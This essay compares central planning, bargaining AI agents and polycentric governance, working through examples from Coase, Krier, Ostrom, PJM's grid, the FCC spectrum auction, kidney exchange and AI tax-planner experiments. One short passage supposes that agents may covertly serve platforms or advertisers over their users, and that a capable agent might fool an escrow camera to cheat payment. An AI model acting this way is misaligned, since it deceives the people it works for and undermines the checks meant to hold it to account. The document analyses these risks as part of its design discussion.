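Agents who dislike a plan may be able to leave, alone or together. Economists say an outcome is in the core if no group could make all its members better off by acting on its own. At the loading dock, timetable Y gives firms B and C only $5,000 between them. If any two firms could make $11,000 together at another dock, B and C would leave. But if A compensates them so that the three firms end up with $5,000, $6,000 and $6,000, every pair has at least $11,000 and nobody gains by leaving.

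If each pair of firms could make $12,000 elsewhere, no compensation would keep all three firms in the plan. The three pairs would need $36,000 in total, but they would have only $34,000, because each firm belongs to two pairs and the firms' $17,000 is counted twice. Some pair would always do better by leaving, even if that lowered the three firms' total, so the core is empty. Checking whether the core is empty also takes a lot of information, because 30 agents can form more than a billion groups.

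Shadow prices solve the problem in one important case, when agents pool their resources in a linear programme. The game theorist Guillermo Owen proved in 1975 that paying each agent the shadow price of what it contributes then gives an outcome in the core. In the pump and valve plant, an owner who contributes 60 tonnes of steel and 20 hours of work receives 60 + 60 = 120 points. That owner could make only 20 pumps alone, worth 100. At shadow prices no product is worth more than the resources it uses, so no group can use its own resources to make products worth more than its payment. The proof assumes that everyone has the same production methods, so a group with a better method that the centre doesn't know about may still gain by leaving.

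## Bargaining agents and several centres as alternatives

Agents who are free to leave a central plan may also be able to do without one by making deals with each other. The economist Ronald Coase worked out what such deals could achieve if making them took no money, time or effort. AI agents have revived interest in his argument because they could make deals using very little of each.

### Coase's cattle

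Pigou's followers asked how to restrain whoever causes an externality, such as a factory owner whose smoke bothers the neighbours. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, replied that preventing harm to one party also harms the other, so the aim should be to avoid the larger loss. For example, cattle that stray onto a neighbour's land destroy crops, but protecting the crops can mean producing less meat.

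In Coase's example, a herd of two steers destroys 3 tons of a farmer's crop each year, and a herd of three destroys 6 tons. A ton sells for $1, so the third steer costs the farmer $3. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, he will keep the third steer only if it earns him more than $3. If the law does not make him pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to remove the steer, so keeping it means turning down $3. Under either law, he will keep a steer that would earn $4 and remove one that would earn $2, so the law affects only who pays whom.

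Agents who bargain can also find remedies that a rule about damages would not provide. Suppose a farmer earns $2 from a field after costs, and a cattle-raiser has to pay the farmer $3 a year for the crops destroyed there. If the cattle-raiser instead pays the farmer $2.50 to leave the field unplanted, both are 50 cents better off.

Coase considered it very unrealistic to assume that bargaining costs nothing. People have to find one another, agree on terms, write a contract and check that the others keep to it. If that costs more than the deal would gain, they won't make the deal, and the rights the law first gave them will determine the outcome. A single firm could then buy both farms and settle the matter with an instruction, or the government could regulate. Coase thought economists overrated regulation, but he accepted that it might well do better when smoke affects many people.

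AI could make bargaining practical for much larger groups, but it should also lower the cost of administration. The same models that negotiate for a street's residents could help the city's traffic office plan routes. Coase's test compares the cost of bargaining with the cost of administration, so AI strengthens the case for bargaining only if it lowers the first cost by more than the second.

### A lorry pays to enter a street

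Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, wants personal AI agents to negotiate over pollution, noise and building. The state would guarantee rights, enforce contracts and ban acts too catastrophic to price, such as releasing a pathogen. One of his examples is a delivery lorry that wants to use a residential street. With some invented numbers, it might go like this:

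1. A family's agent knows that their child has asthma and that they would put up with a diesel lorry for $3. Each of the other 19 households would accept 10 cents.
2. The households' agents add up these amounts and post a "clean air fee" of $4.90.
3. The lorry's agent works out that the street saves $6 compared with the detour, so it accepts. On a day when the child is ill, the family raises its price to $5. The fee becomes $6.90, and the lorry takes the detour. If a neighbour in labour needs the road, the agents drop the price to zero.
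4. The lorry's agent puts the fee in escrow, an account neither side controls. A camera confirms that the lorry has passed, and the households get their money.
5. If the company refuses to pay, its reputation suffers and a court can enforce the agreement.

This works better than a ban on diesel lorries, which would rule out the deal on ordinary days, and better than a fixed toll of $4.90, which would let the lorry in when the child is ill. No traffic office had to learn about the asthma. But someone other than the residents' agents decided that the residents own the right to clean air, that people in the next street have no claim, and that the camera's record counts as proof.

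### Holdouts

The households have a reason to ask for too much because they can guess that the lorry would pay more than $4.90. If four of them each ask for 40 cents instead of 10, the fee rises to $6.10 and the lorry takes the detour, even though both sides would have gained from the original deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit on private bargaining applies here too.

Larger groups make the problem worse even if nobody lies. Krier describes a developer who needs every homeowner's agreement to put up an ugly building. Suppose each owner's minimum price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10,000, and the developer can afford $8,000 each. The average minimum is only $5,000, so with many owners the project is almost certainly worth building. Yet each owner has a 20% chance of wanting more than $8,000. The chance that everyone accepts is about 11% with ten owners and about one in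 five billion with 100.

Krier proposes a bargaining club in which owners privately enter their minimum prices, software combines these into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same payment. He says owners can't raise their payment by overstating their minimum, but that is true only if the payment doesn't depend on the minimum they enter. If everyone must agree and everyone gets the same amount, that amount has to be at least the highest minimum, so the most demanding owner sets it.

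The club could instead let 70% of its members bind the rest. The project would then go ahead about 88% of the time with ten owners and about 99% of the time with 100. But on average one owner in five would want more than $8,000, and these owners would lose if the majority overruled them. The rule would also make the club a small central authority. Owners might well agree to it before they know which side they will be on, but a determined holdout can refuse to join.

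Krier also proposes a yearly fee on whatever price an owner declares. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a developer will accept the declared price. Raising the price by $1,000 then brings in an extra $50 a year on average, as long as it doesn't put the developer off. A 2% fee adds only $20 to the owner's costs, so the owner still gains by overstating. An 8% fee adds $80, so the owner does better to declare less than they would accept. Owners do best by declaring honestly only when the fee rate matches the chance of a sale, which differs between places and changes over time. Somebody has to estimate that chance, which makes the fee-setter a central rule-maker. The fee also falls hardest on people who value their quiet highly but have little cash.

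Krier would also make any group that vetoes a project compensate the people who lose from the veto, such as tenants who would have paid lower rents. This reverses the initial assignment of rights, because owners who must pay to refuse no longer have the right to refuse. Somebody also has to calculate how much their refusal costs everyone else.

### Who starts with the right, and who has the better agent

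Suppose the lorry has the right to use the street. By Coase's argument, it should still take the detour when the child is ill, because the residents lose $6.90 if it comes and could pay it $6.50 to stay away. But if the family can spend only $2, the residents can raise at most $3.90 between them, and the lorry comes. Who holds the right then determines who breathes the fumes as well as who pays. The other households also have a reason to contribute nothing and let their neighbours pay.

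Krier accepts this, and adds that people often demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the initial allocation tends to persist. He would start from existing law and leave changes to democratic politics. This is reasonable, but it takes one of the most important decisions out of the bargaining. The same question arises when a central plan compensates agents or uses Nash's fallbacks.

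Wealth matters even when residents hold the right, because people who need money will accept fumes for less. They are at least paid, unlike the poorer household in the earlier example, which got the lorries and no payment. For community values such as neighbourhood character, Krier would replace prices with votes that count everyone equally. Yet he uses price to settle the dispute over the ugly building, which is about neighbourhood character. Some authority has to decide which disputes are settled by price and which by vote, because the agents can't.

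Some agents may bargain better than others. Tomašev and colleagues cite early findings that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. Krier points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, but phones, unlike bargaining agents, don't negotiate against each other. *The Coasean Singularity?* expects competition to push down the price of agents, since copying software costs almost nothing. But if an agent does better with more computing power, its price could rise with the amount at stake.

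Public money could narrow the gap. Krier suggests vouchers for legal help and democratic participation, and a basic computing allowance that people can spend as they like. He prefers not to rely on vouchers alone because a central list of essential services would bring back the planner he wants to avoid. An allowance needs a central budget, but no central body has to judge how people should use it, so it involves less central planning than his other remedies.

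A free agent may still not be loyal to its user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may also serve. *The Coasean Singularity?* compares the agents a platform lends to its customers with the shoes a bowling alley lends to players. Such agents are convenient and fit the platform well, but they may steer customers towards whatever the platform wants to sell.

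Enforcement also gets harder when one side is much more capable. A reader pointed out on the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published Krier's essay, that a powerful agent might cheat the payment system. Escrow protects the $4.90 only if the lorry's agent can't fool the camera. Krier concedes that no outside court can hold the state to its own bargains, but he hopes that public records and automated audits will discourage officials from breaking them.

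### Ostrom's fishers

Krier also draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage fisheries, forests and water. Most of those communities made rules and policed them rather than negotiating a price for each use.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described the Turkish town of Alanya, where about a hundred fishers had been fighting over the best spots. After years of trial and error, they made a list of named spots, far enough apart that one boat's nets didn't block another's. Each September they drew lots for starting places, and every day each boat moved to the next spot. Anyone who took a good spot out of turn would meet the crew whose turn it was, so enforcement took little effort. An official would have needed long experience of fishing there to make the same list.

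The fishers had some support from government. National law let cooperatives make local arrangements, and the fishers lodged their list with the mayor and the local police. This is a modest case of polycentric governance, in which several partly independent centres of decision have overlapping responsibilities.

Ostrom found that long-lasting arrangements for sharing a resource tended to have several features in common. Everyone knew who could use the resource and where its boundaries were. The rules suited local conditions, and most of the people who had to follow them could help change them. Monitors answered to the users, penalties started small and grew with repeated offences, and people had a cheap way to settle disputes. The government recognised the users' right to organise. For large resources such as river basins, local groups belonged to wider ones that handled the problems they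 shared.

These conditions come from arrangements that survived, so they don't prove that a new group can succeed by copying them. At Bodrum, elsewhere on the Turkish coast, the fishers split into groups with conflicting interests and never agreed on workable rules. Small centres can also push their problems onto each other. If residents keep lorries off one street, the lorries may use the next one, and only a body that covers both streets can weigh the interests of both sets of residents. A banned AI agent might also return under a new name, which a fisher in a small town can't easily do.

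### Auctions, missions and oversight

*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes combining markets with several levels of control. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving each user the same number of tokens, which their agents can use to bid for shared resources such as computing time. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered such an auction fair if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover tokens to their own.

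Equal tokens would help the poorer of the two households on the lorries' possible routes. That household would pay only $300 to avoid the lorries, while the richer one would pay $1,000. If each had 100 tokens, the poorer household might bid 40 and win because the richer one cared more about other things and bid only 20. But a better agent may still bid more cleverly, people without agents have no say, and richer users regain their advantage if they can freely buy tokens with dollars. Someone also has to stop one person from collecting several allotments, perhaps by requiring an iris scan. Fairness can also reduce the total, as choosing X does at the loading dock.

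For larger aims, public bodies could set a shared mission, such as managing a university campus's electricity grid, and reward agents that contribute to it. The mission works like a central objective function, but the agents decide how to pursue it. Tomašev and colleagues cite critics who say that mission-led policy oversimplifies problems, favours chosen winners and harms other goals. Rewarding results instead of particular solutions should reduce the favouritism, but a narrow mission can still harm other goals.

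Oversight would have three levels. Automated monitors would watch transactions, automated adjudicators could freeze a suspicious account while they gathered evidence, and human experts would handle the hardest cases. Giving each community its own currency might keep a crash in one from spreading to the rest.

In this design, the agents decide who gets what, but the centre still supplies identities, tokens, missions and emergency brakes. The design is polycentric in Ostrom's sense if communities can change their own rules, rather than merely having their own tokens. Tomašev and colleagues recommend supervised pilots because nobody yet knows whether the parts work together.

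### When everyone can apply for everything

Making transactions easier can create new externalities. *The Coasean Singularity?* gives the example of AI agents that flood employers with job applications. Suppose there are 1,000 job seekers and 100 employers with one vacancy each. If applying takes an evening, each person might apply for five jobs, so each employer receives an average of 50 applications. At three minutes each, reading them takes two and a half hours. If an agent can apply for a cent, everyone applies for all 100 jobs. Each employer then receives 1,000 applications and needs 50 hours to read them.

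The extra applications resemble the extra drivers on Pigou's second road, since each applicant ignores the time they take from others. Employers can use AI to read applications faster, but they can no longer judge how much an applicant wants the job by the effort put into applying. *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that platforms will charge fees or set limits so that applying shows real interest again, which would put a central rule-maker back in the market.

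Shoppers' agents could make prices easier to compare, but firms may respond by making their pricing more confusing. A firm that learns a customer's preferences from an agent may also charge that customer more. *The Coasean Singularity?* concludes that the overall effect on welfare is uncertain.

AI agents could help central mechanisms as well. In deferred acceptance, applicants apply to their first choices, and each employer provisionally keeps the best applicant and rejects the others. Rejected applicants then try their next choices, until none of them has anywhere left to apply. At the end, no applicant and employer both prefer each other to their matches, and applicants can't gain by lying about their preferences. Few job markets use this method, partly because people would have to rank so many employers. If agents could produce the rankings, a central computer could run the process without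 huge numbers of applications.

### Which arrangement suits which task

| Feature of the task | One plan | Bargaining | Several centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must share one outcome | Suitable if the centre has good data and authority | Suitable for a few parties, but one holdout can block a large group | Suitable only if someone can settle disagreements |
| Seconds count | Suitable if the centre sees the whole situation | Needs prices agreed beforehand | Suitable if each centre can act alone |
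| People rely on tacit knowledge | Misses what the data don't capture | Suitable, because people can judge an offer without explaining why | Suitable if a community shares the knowledge |
| People disagree about values | Imposes one set of weights | Gives the rich more influence | Suitable if people can live under different rules |

The number of agents can matter as much as these features. Three firms can negotiate a timetable for a loading dock, but thousands of passengers and freight companies can't each have a veto over a national railway timetable. When a decision can't be divided, the case for one plan therefore gets stronger as more people have to share it.

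Urgency can favour either a centre or the person on the spot. An ambulance dispatcher who can see every vehicle should choose which one to send, but the crew should decide how to get a patient down a narrow staircase. There is no time to bargain over either decision, though a city could negotiate beforehand over how many ambulances each district gets.

Better AI may change which tasks count as tacit. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* reports research showing that central matching works well when people can easily describe what they want and breaks down when they can't. A customer can ask for a punctual, affordable builder but may struggle to describe their taste in living-room design. Language models are good at turning loose descriptions into data a matching system can use, so some of these tasks could move from search and bargaining to a central match.

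Conflicts over values are easiest to divide among several centres when the effects stay local. One neighbourhood can allow loud music on Saturdays while another forbids it, and people who can afford to move can choose between them. Two towns on the same river can't choose different levels of pollution in the water they share. They need a common limit, and equal votes are a better way to set it than prices if the aim is to keep wealth from deciding. Factories can then trade permits within that limit, and each town can decide how to use its own riverbank.

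## Central optimisers already in use

Single programs already compute plans for parties with conflicting interests. One kind decides which power plants run, another decided which American television stations kept their channels, and a third matches kidney patients with other patients' donors. None of these programs is a general-purpose AI, though machine learning helped tune the television one.

| | Electricity | Television spectrum | Kidney exchange |
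|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Plants' offers, demand, state of the network | Stations' answers to falling prices, wireless companies' bids | Medical data on patients and their willing donors |
| Objective | Meet demand at the lowest cost | Clear channels while giving up as little valuable broadcasting as possible | Most transplants, often with extra weight for some patients |
| Constraints | Limits of lines and plants | Interference between stations | Blood and tissue compatibility |
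| Output | How much each plant produces | Who sells, and a channel for everyone else | Who receives whose kidney |
| Payments | A price at each place, plus side payments | The last price each seller accepted | None for the kidney |

### Two towns and a power line

PJM Interconnection runs the grid for more than 67 million people in all or parts of 13 American states and Washington, D.C. Its market had 1,111 members at the end of 2025, according to the *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent monitor. Plant owners submit offers, and PJM's software chooses the cheapest combination that meets demand, once for the day ahead and again in real time.

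Suppose the grid has only two towns, West and East. West's plant offers up to 200 megawatt-hours (MWh) an hour at $20 each, and East's plant offers the same amount at $50. West needs 50 MWh and East needs 100. West's plant could supply both towns for $3,000, but the line between them carries only 60 MWh. The cheapest feasible plan therefore takes 110 MWh from West's plant and 40 from East's, at a cost of $4,200.

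The locational price is the cost of supplying one more MWh in a particular place. It is $20 in West and $50 in East, because the line is full. The line's shadow price is the difference, $30. A single price couldn't support this plan. At $50 everywhere, West's plant would earn more by producing all 200 MWh, and at $20 East's plant would shut down. With two prices, neither plant gains by departing from the plan.

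Customers pay $1,000 in West and $5,000 in East, while the plants receive $4,200. The remaining $1,800 is the line's 60 MWh multiplied by $30. In PJM, such congestion costs were about $3.17 billion in 2025, although customers received about $2.3 billion in credits from rights in the network.

Locational prices can fail to cover a plant's costs when it has to pay to start. If East's plant spends $1,000 on starting up, its costs for the hour are $3,000, but its sales bring in only $2,000. A price of $75 would cover the gap, but the plant would then want to sell 200 MWh instead of 40. The operator can instead keep the price at $50 and pay the missing $1,000 separately, as a side payment that grid operators call uplift.

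Uplift totalled $764.8 million in 2025, according to Monitoring Analytics' slides, *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). That was nearly three times the 2024 figure, but only about 1% of PJM's billing. More than half of it fell in January, and two units at the Chalk Point plant collected 22% of the year's total. PJM (2025) acknowledged that heavy uplift often means prices don't fully reward what plants do to keep the system reliable. Monitoring Analytics has recommended since 2018 that PJM stop paying uplift to plants that don't follow its instructions, but PJM has not adopted the recommendation.

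### Plants that can name their price

The owner of East's plant has a reason to lie about its costs. With the line full, 40 MWh must come from that plant, so the owner could offer them at $500 instead of $50. PJM uses the three pivotal supplier test to detect this kind of market power. It checks whether the remaining suppliers could relieve the shortage if the owner and its two largest rivals all withheld their output. If they couldn't, PJM can replace the owner's offer with one based on the plant's costs.

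Monitoring Analytics judged the energy market's results competitive in 2025 because offers from the plants that set the price were generally at or close to cost. The average price rose by 50%, to $50.73 per MWh, but fuel and similar costs accounted for 58.5% of the increase.

But the safeguards have gaps. The day-ahead market as a whole failed the monitor's test for a competitive structure on 95.3% of days, and no PJM rule limits market power at that level. Local owners can also avoid the caps, for example by declaring that a plant is less flexible than it is. The monitor classed $6.35 of the average price as related to market power. PJM's approved improvement depends on new software that is years late and has no firm delivery date.

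Even a goal of "lowest cost" leaves officials with choices to make. When keeping within a line's limit would cost too much, the software applies a penalty price that someone set in advance. These penalties added $5.65 to the average price in 2025, and the monitor lists them among PJM's "arbitrary mechanisms for raising prices". The software counts pollution only to the extent that plants have to pay for it. Charges for carbon dioxide made up $2.23 of the average price, regardless of how much harm the emissions did.

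### Buying back television channels

In 2016 and 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ran an "incentive auction". It paid some television stations to give up their channels, moved others to new ones and sold the freed frequencies for wireless internet. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal (2017), in *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation*, explain that the FCC couldn't simply calculate the best plan because it would have needed information from broadcasters and wireless companies, who could all gain by distorting it. All three advised the FCC on the auction, so much of the evidence about it comes from its designers.

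They illustrate the problem with three stations, to which we add some numbers. North and South both broadcast on channel 4. They are too far apart to interfere with each other, but neither can share a channel with Central, which lies between them and uses channel 3. A wireless company would pay $10 million for channel 4 everywhere. North is worth $2 million to its owner, South $3 million and Central $6 million.

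If North and South own channel 4 in their areas, either can block the sale. North could demand up to $7 million, the company's offer minus South's $3 million, and South could demand up to $8 million. Together they could demand $15 million for something worth $10 million. But in 2012 Congress gave stations only the right to reach their existing audience without interference, on whatever channel the FCC chose, so the FCC could instead buy out Central and move North and South to channel 3. With Central as a competitor, VCG payments would be $3 million to North and $4 million to South, which the wireless company's money would cover.

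### Why VCG was impractical

To use VCG across the country, the FCC would have had to find the most valuable set of stations that could stay on the air, then solve a similar problem to calculate each seller's payment. The designers couldn't solve even one national problem exactly with weeks of computing time on high-performance computers.

An approximate solution would not have been accurate enough to set the payments. Milgrom and Segal (2019), in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, point out that each VCG price is a small difference between two very large totals. Suppose 2,000 stations are worth an average of $5 million each, or $10 billion together. An error of 1% in one total would change a station's payment by $100 million, 20 times the average station's value. Owners also couldn't have checked the calculation, because the law kept bids confidential.

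### How the clock auction worked

The FCC used a descending-clock auction instead.

1. The FCC offers each station a high opening price to give up its channel.
2. Before cutting a station's price, the software checks whether that station could still fit into the remaining channels, along with all those already staying on the air.
3. If it fits, the price falls. The owner either accepts the lower price or leaves the auction for good and keeps broadcasting.
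4. If it doesn't fit, or the software can't find out in time, the price freezes.
5. When no price can fall any further, the stations still in the auction sell at the last price they accepted.

An owner with one station can bid well without understanding the software or trusting the FCC's calculations. The price never rises, and the owner can leave after any cut, so the best strategy is to stay until the price falls below what the station is worth. Sellers never have to reveal the lowest price they would take, only that they would accept the final price.

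The FCC offered stations different prices, in proportion to the square root of the product of a station's audience and the number of stations it might interfere with. Suppose Central's price is always 1.5 times the others'. Central leaves the auction at $6 million, when North and South are each offered $4 million. Their prices then freeze, because neither can share channel 3 with Central. The FCC buys both for a total of $8 million, which is the efficient choice.

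If Central's price is 2.5 times the others', South leaves first, at $3 million. Central's price then freezes at $7.5 million, and North leaves later. The FCC buys Central, taking a station worth $6 million off the air instead of two worth $5 million together. The auction is a good rule of thumb, but its results depend on how well the FCC chooses the weights.

### Fitting 2,990 stations into fewer channels

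The software's task in step 2 is NP-hard. The designers estimated that the number of ways to assign almost 3,000 stations to 29 channels has roughly 4,300 digits. Just measuring all the interference in one assignment took days of computing.

The FCC made the task easier by changing what counted as interference to a test on pairs of stations. No single station could interfere with more than 0.5% of another's audience. The designers could then write the constraints in advance as about 2.7 million rules, such as "stations A and B can't both use channel 20". Several neighbours together could interfere with more than 0.5% of a station's audience, though in simulations the total was never much larger.

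The designers then built a solver for this one problem. They generated more than a million practice cases from simulated auctions and used an automated search to tune a set of eight algorithms to work well together on them. The result solved over 96% of new cases within a minute, compared with about 80% for the best off-the-shelf solver. The real auction needed about 75,000 checks. If a check ran out of time, a station's price might freeze too early and the FCC might overpay it, but the FCC would never promise a station a channel that didn't exist.

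### What the auction achieved

The FCC first tried to clear 126 megahertz (MHz) of spectrum. Broadcasters wanted $86.4 billion for it, while wireless companies offered $23.5 billion. The FCC reduced its target three times before the wireless companies' offers covered the cost. The final plan cleared 84 MHz, of which 70 went to mobile licences and 14 to unlicensed uses. Wireless companies paid $19.8 billion, broadcasters received $10.05 billion, and over $7 billion was left for the Treasury after expenses. All but 175 of the 2,990 American and Canadian stations stayed on the air.

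Nobody has computed the national optimum, so this cannot be compared with it. In a smaller test, the designers simulated 202 stations in and around New York. On average, the stations that the clock auction removed were worth 5% more than those the optimal plan would have removed, which is a small loss. Payments to broadcasters were 24% lower than under VCG. The average VCG calculation used more than 90 days of processor time, compared with an hour and a half for the clock auction.

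The simulation assumed that each station had a separate owner who bid truthfully. In reality, investors had bought several stations in the same markets, and an owner who withdraws one can raise the price of the rest. Because the bids are confidential, Milgrom and Segal concede that it is hard to tell how much this mattered.

*Incentive Auction Design Alternatives* (Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues, 2023) also simulated the auction as if the FCC had known the final target from the start. It found that lowering the target in stages raised average payments by between 4% and 50%, depending on the assumptions. The custom solver was worth the effort, since the best existing solver could have raised both payments and the value of the stations lost by more than 20%.

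### Swapping kidney donors

Many kidney patients have a willing donor, often a friend or relative, whose blood or tissue type doesn't match. Two such pairs can swap donors, or three pairs can pass kidneys round in a cycle. A donor with no particular patient in mind can also start a chain, in which each patient's own donor gives to the next patient. According to NBER's *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, a 2018 summary of research on the American system, about 800 patients a year received a transplant this way.

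A program can list the possible cycles and chains and then choose among them. Let t_c be the number of transplants in cycle or chain c, and let y_c be 1 if the program uses it and 0 if not. The problem is to

maximise Σ t_c y_c, where the chosen cycles and chains include each pair at most once

Hospitals usually perform all the operations in a kidney exchange cycle at the same time, because otherwise a donor could back out once their own patient had received a kidney. They therefore keep cycles short.

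### Why hospitals keep the easy matches

Suppose patient-donor pairs 1 and 2 are at the same hospital and can swap with each other. Pairs 3 and 4 are elsewhere and can't swap with each other, but pair 3 could swap with pair 1, and pair 4 with pair 2. A national program would arrange those two swaps, for four transplants. If the hospital matches its own pairs instead, only two patients get a kidney. The hospital's two patients get kidneys either way, so it has little reason to register them with the program.

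Sometimes joining would hurt the hospital's patients. Suppose the only alternative to matching pairs 1 and 2 is a cycle of pairs 1, 3 and 4. The national program would choose the cycle, because three transplants are better than two, and pair 2 would get no transplant. A hospital that expected this would keep pairs 1 and 2 to itself.

According to VoxEU's *Market failure in kidney exchange*, hospitals register only a fraction of their patients with national platforms, and many register none. Most participating hospitals still tend to arrange exchanges internally, where inefficient matches are more likely. For example, a hospital may give a kidney from a donor with blood type O to a patient who could have taken another type. Type O patients can only take type O kidneys, so that match can leave one of them without a transplant.

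*Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) identifies two problems. Hospitals bear costs but only partly consider the benefits to their patients, and platforms don't reward hospitals enough for submitting the pairs that make the most other transplants possible. The paper estimates that fixing these problems could increase exchange transplants by 30% to 63%, or about 240 to 500 more patients a year on a base of 800.

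The United States had three large national platforms that hospitals could join voluntarily, but hospitals still arranged most exchanges themselves. A platform could guarantee that no hospital gets fewer transplants by joining. In the second example, this would mean giving up the cycle of three. *Individual Rationality and Participation in Large Scale Multihospital Kidney Exchange* finds that such a guarantee loses few transplants in almost every large pool, though it loses many in the worst case. It also finds that failing to provide the guarantee could lose many transplants.

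A guarantee removes the penalty for joining but doesn't reward a hospital for the extra transplants its pairs make possible. A platform could do that with points, which a hospital would earn by submitting useful pairs and use to get matches for its harder cases. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the full gain requires either compulsory participation or a combination of new rules for rewarding hospitals and changes to how they are reimbursed.

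### When one program can do the job

All these programs work on a narrow problem with constraints that people can measure, such as a power line's capacity or a patient's blood type. The measurements needn't be perfect, and PJM's monitor still finds errors in how the software represents power lines and plants. But when a calculation goes wrong, engineers or doctors can usually see which limit it has broken.

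The programs also start from an objective that people have already chosen. PJM doesn't decide whether a hospital deserves electricity more than a casino does, and the FCC used the station owners' bids instead of judging the merits of each station's programmes. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* argues, building on Mises, that a computer needs such human judgements, and electricity and spectrum fit this argument well. PJM, like Walmart, also plans with the help of market prices. Gas alone accounted for 44% of PJM's average power price in 2025, and the plants buy that gas in outside markets.

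Kidney exchange is a partial exception because it works without prices. It can do so because its objective is simple, with each transplant counting about the same. The system loses transplants because that objective doesn't account for hospitals' costs and contributions.

An outside authority matters as much as the calculation. Federal rules require independent monitoring of PJM, and Congress changed broadcasters' rights before the auction began. Kidney platforms can't make hospitals register their patients, and have the worst participation problem. But they also can't pay for kidneys, so we can't tell from these cases alone whether more authority or better rewards would help most.

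PJM has been less successful at securing enough power plants for the future. Its separate auctions for future capacity rely on forecasts and investors' expectations, and Monitoring Analytics judged their results uncompetitive. The auction for 2027/28 fell about 6,500 megawatts short of its reliability target, mainly because of growing demand from data centres. A faster dispatch program can't settle who should pay for new plants. The monitor wants data centres to bring their own new generation or accept being cut off first when power is short.

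The best candidates for new central optimisers are therefore problems that resemble the spectrum auction. Newman and colleagues suggest water rights in the western United States, which vary by location and are hard to adapt to new uses. Some irrigation water flows back into rivers, so one farmer's sale can affect how much water others have. A program could account for this if hydrologists can measure the flow and the law makes clear what each farmer owns. Planning which crops and cities the region should have in thirty years would be much harder, because the program would need values for things that nobody can yet bid on.

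## Experiments with AI planners and AI markets

Researchers can give the same problem to a planner and to a market of AI agents and compare the results, whereas nobody can rerun the American spectrum auction with bargaining agents to see which works better. What these experiments show depends on whose aims the agents serve. Agents with one owner may misjudge what they can do, but they gain nothing by deceiving the planner, while agents with separate owners may hide what they know or ignore the plan. If a planner succeeds with a one-owner team, that is evidence that it can learn and calculate enough to coordinate the agents, but not that agents with separate owners would report honestly or follow the plan.

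### Planners that set taxes

In 2020, researchers at the software company Salesforce introduced the AI Economist, in which a learning program set taxes for simulated workers. The workers gathered wood and stone, traded and built houses, each learning to maximise its own utility. The researchers reported that the tax rates the planner learned scored 16% higher on equality multiplied by total output than a standard tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. This was a toy economy with two materials, so the result is weak evidence about real taxes.

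In DeepMind's 2022 "Democratic AI" experiment, four human players each received a sum of money, some more than others, and chose how much to put into a shared fund. The fund grew and was then divided among them according to a rule. DeepMind trained a program to find a rule that players would vote for. The rule it found rewarded people for the share of their own money they had put in, and it won more votes than standard alternatives such as equal shares. However, a rule designed to win majorities can treat a minority badly, and players in a short game have little time to find ways around it.

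In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, for both the planner and 100 workers. They drew the workers' skills from a distribution fitted to American census data and gave each worker a short biography. One worker is an entrepreneur who works over 60 hours a week and sees high taxes as a punishment for success. Workers choose their hours, the planner sets seven tax rates, and everyone gets an equal share of the revenue. The planner maximises the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by that worker's income, so higher earners count for less.

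The planner did better when it left its taxes alone for longer.

| Steps between tax changes | Share of the best achievable welfare |
|---|---|
| 8 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 90.0% |

Workers took about 120 steps to adjust to new taxes, so a planner that changed taxes sooner was judging them before workers had finished adjusting. The number of attempts doesn't explain the pattern, since the planner had about 39 tax years in the first row and only about 23 in the last.

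The main baseline was again Saez's formula, which gives the marginal tax rate at each income:

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a·e)

G is the weight the planner puts on people above that income, a describes how quickly high incomes thin out, and e is how strongly taxable income responds to taxes. If G is 0 and a is 1.5, the rate is 73% when e is 0.25 but only 57% when e is 0.5. Karten and colleagues estimated e once at the start and then held the formula's rates fixed, while their planner could keep learning. Even so, it is unclear how much the planner gained, because they claim higher welfare than the formula achieves in their abstract but only similar welfare in their list of contributions.

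The workers are self-interested, but they can't hide income, and the planner can see the distribution of their utilities, which no tax office could see. The prompts also include coaching. For example, a worker whose utility fell after it cut its hours is told that it needs to work more. *TaxAgent* (2025) describes another language-model planner, which raised equality without much loss of productivity. In all four experiments, the centre makes the rules.

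### A planner that wins in every world

In Fernández Salguero's June 2026 simulation, a planner decides what to produce in artificial economies with 150 industries. The planner receives demand figures with an average error of about 3%, calculates the output needed and raises essential goods to at least 94% of demand where capacity allows. In the two market designs, 140 firms respond to prices over ten rounds. The second has smoother prices and more hedging, which adds some supply. A scoring function combines eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and rights violations, under 25 sets of weights.

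| Mean loss (lower is better) | Planner | Second market | First market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten training worlds | 0.1018 | 0.2679 | 0.3072 |
| Five held-out worlds | 0.1100 | 0.2697 | 0.3127 |
| 100 further worlds | 0.1332 | 0.2870 | 0.3326 |

The planner beat both markets in every world. A search for shocks that would reverse this result found none, though it took only 18 steps from one starting point in each type of world. The closest case was a supply shortage, where the planner's loss reached 96% of the second market's under one set of weights.

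Fernández Salguero nevertheless says the simulation does not show that planning is superior. Only the planner uses the production table, and its rights violations are fixed at zero. He also found that many industries had no firms. The code assigns each firm to an industry at random. The chance that all 140 firms miss a given industry is (149/150)¹⁴⁰, or about 39%, so about 59 of the 150 industries should be empty. In a representative simulated world, 61 were empty (40.7%). No firm can enter an empty industry, however high the price rises, while the planner sets a target for every industry.

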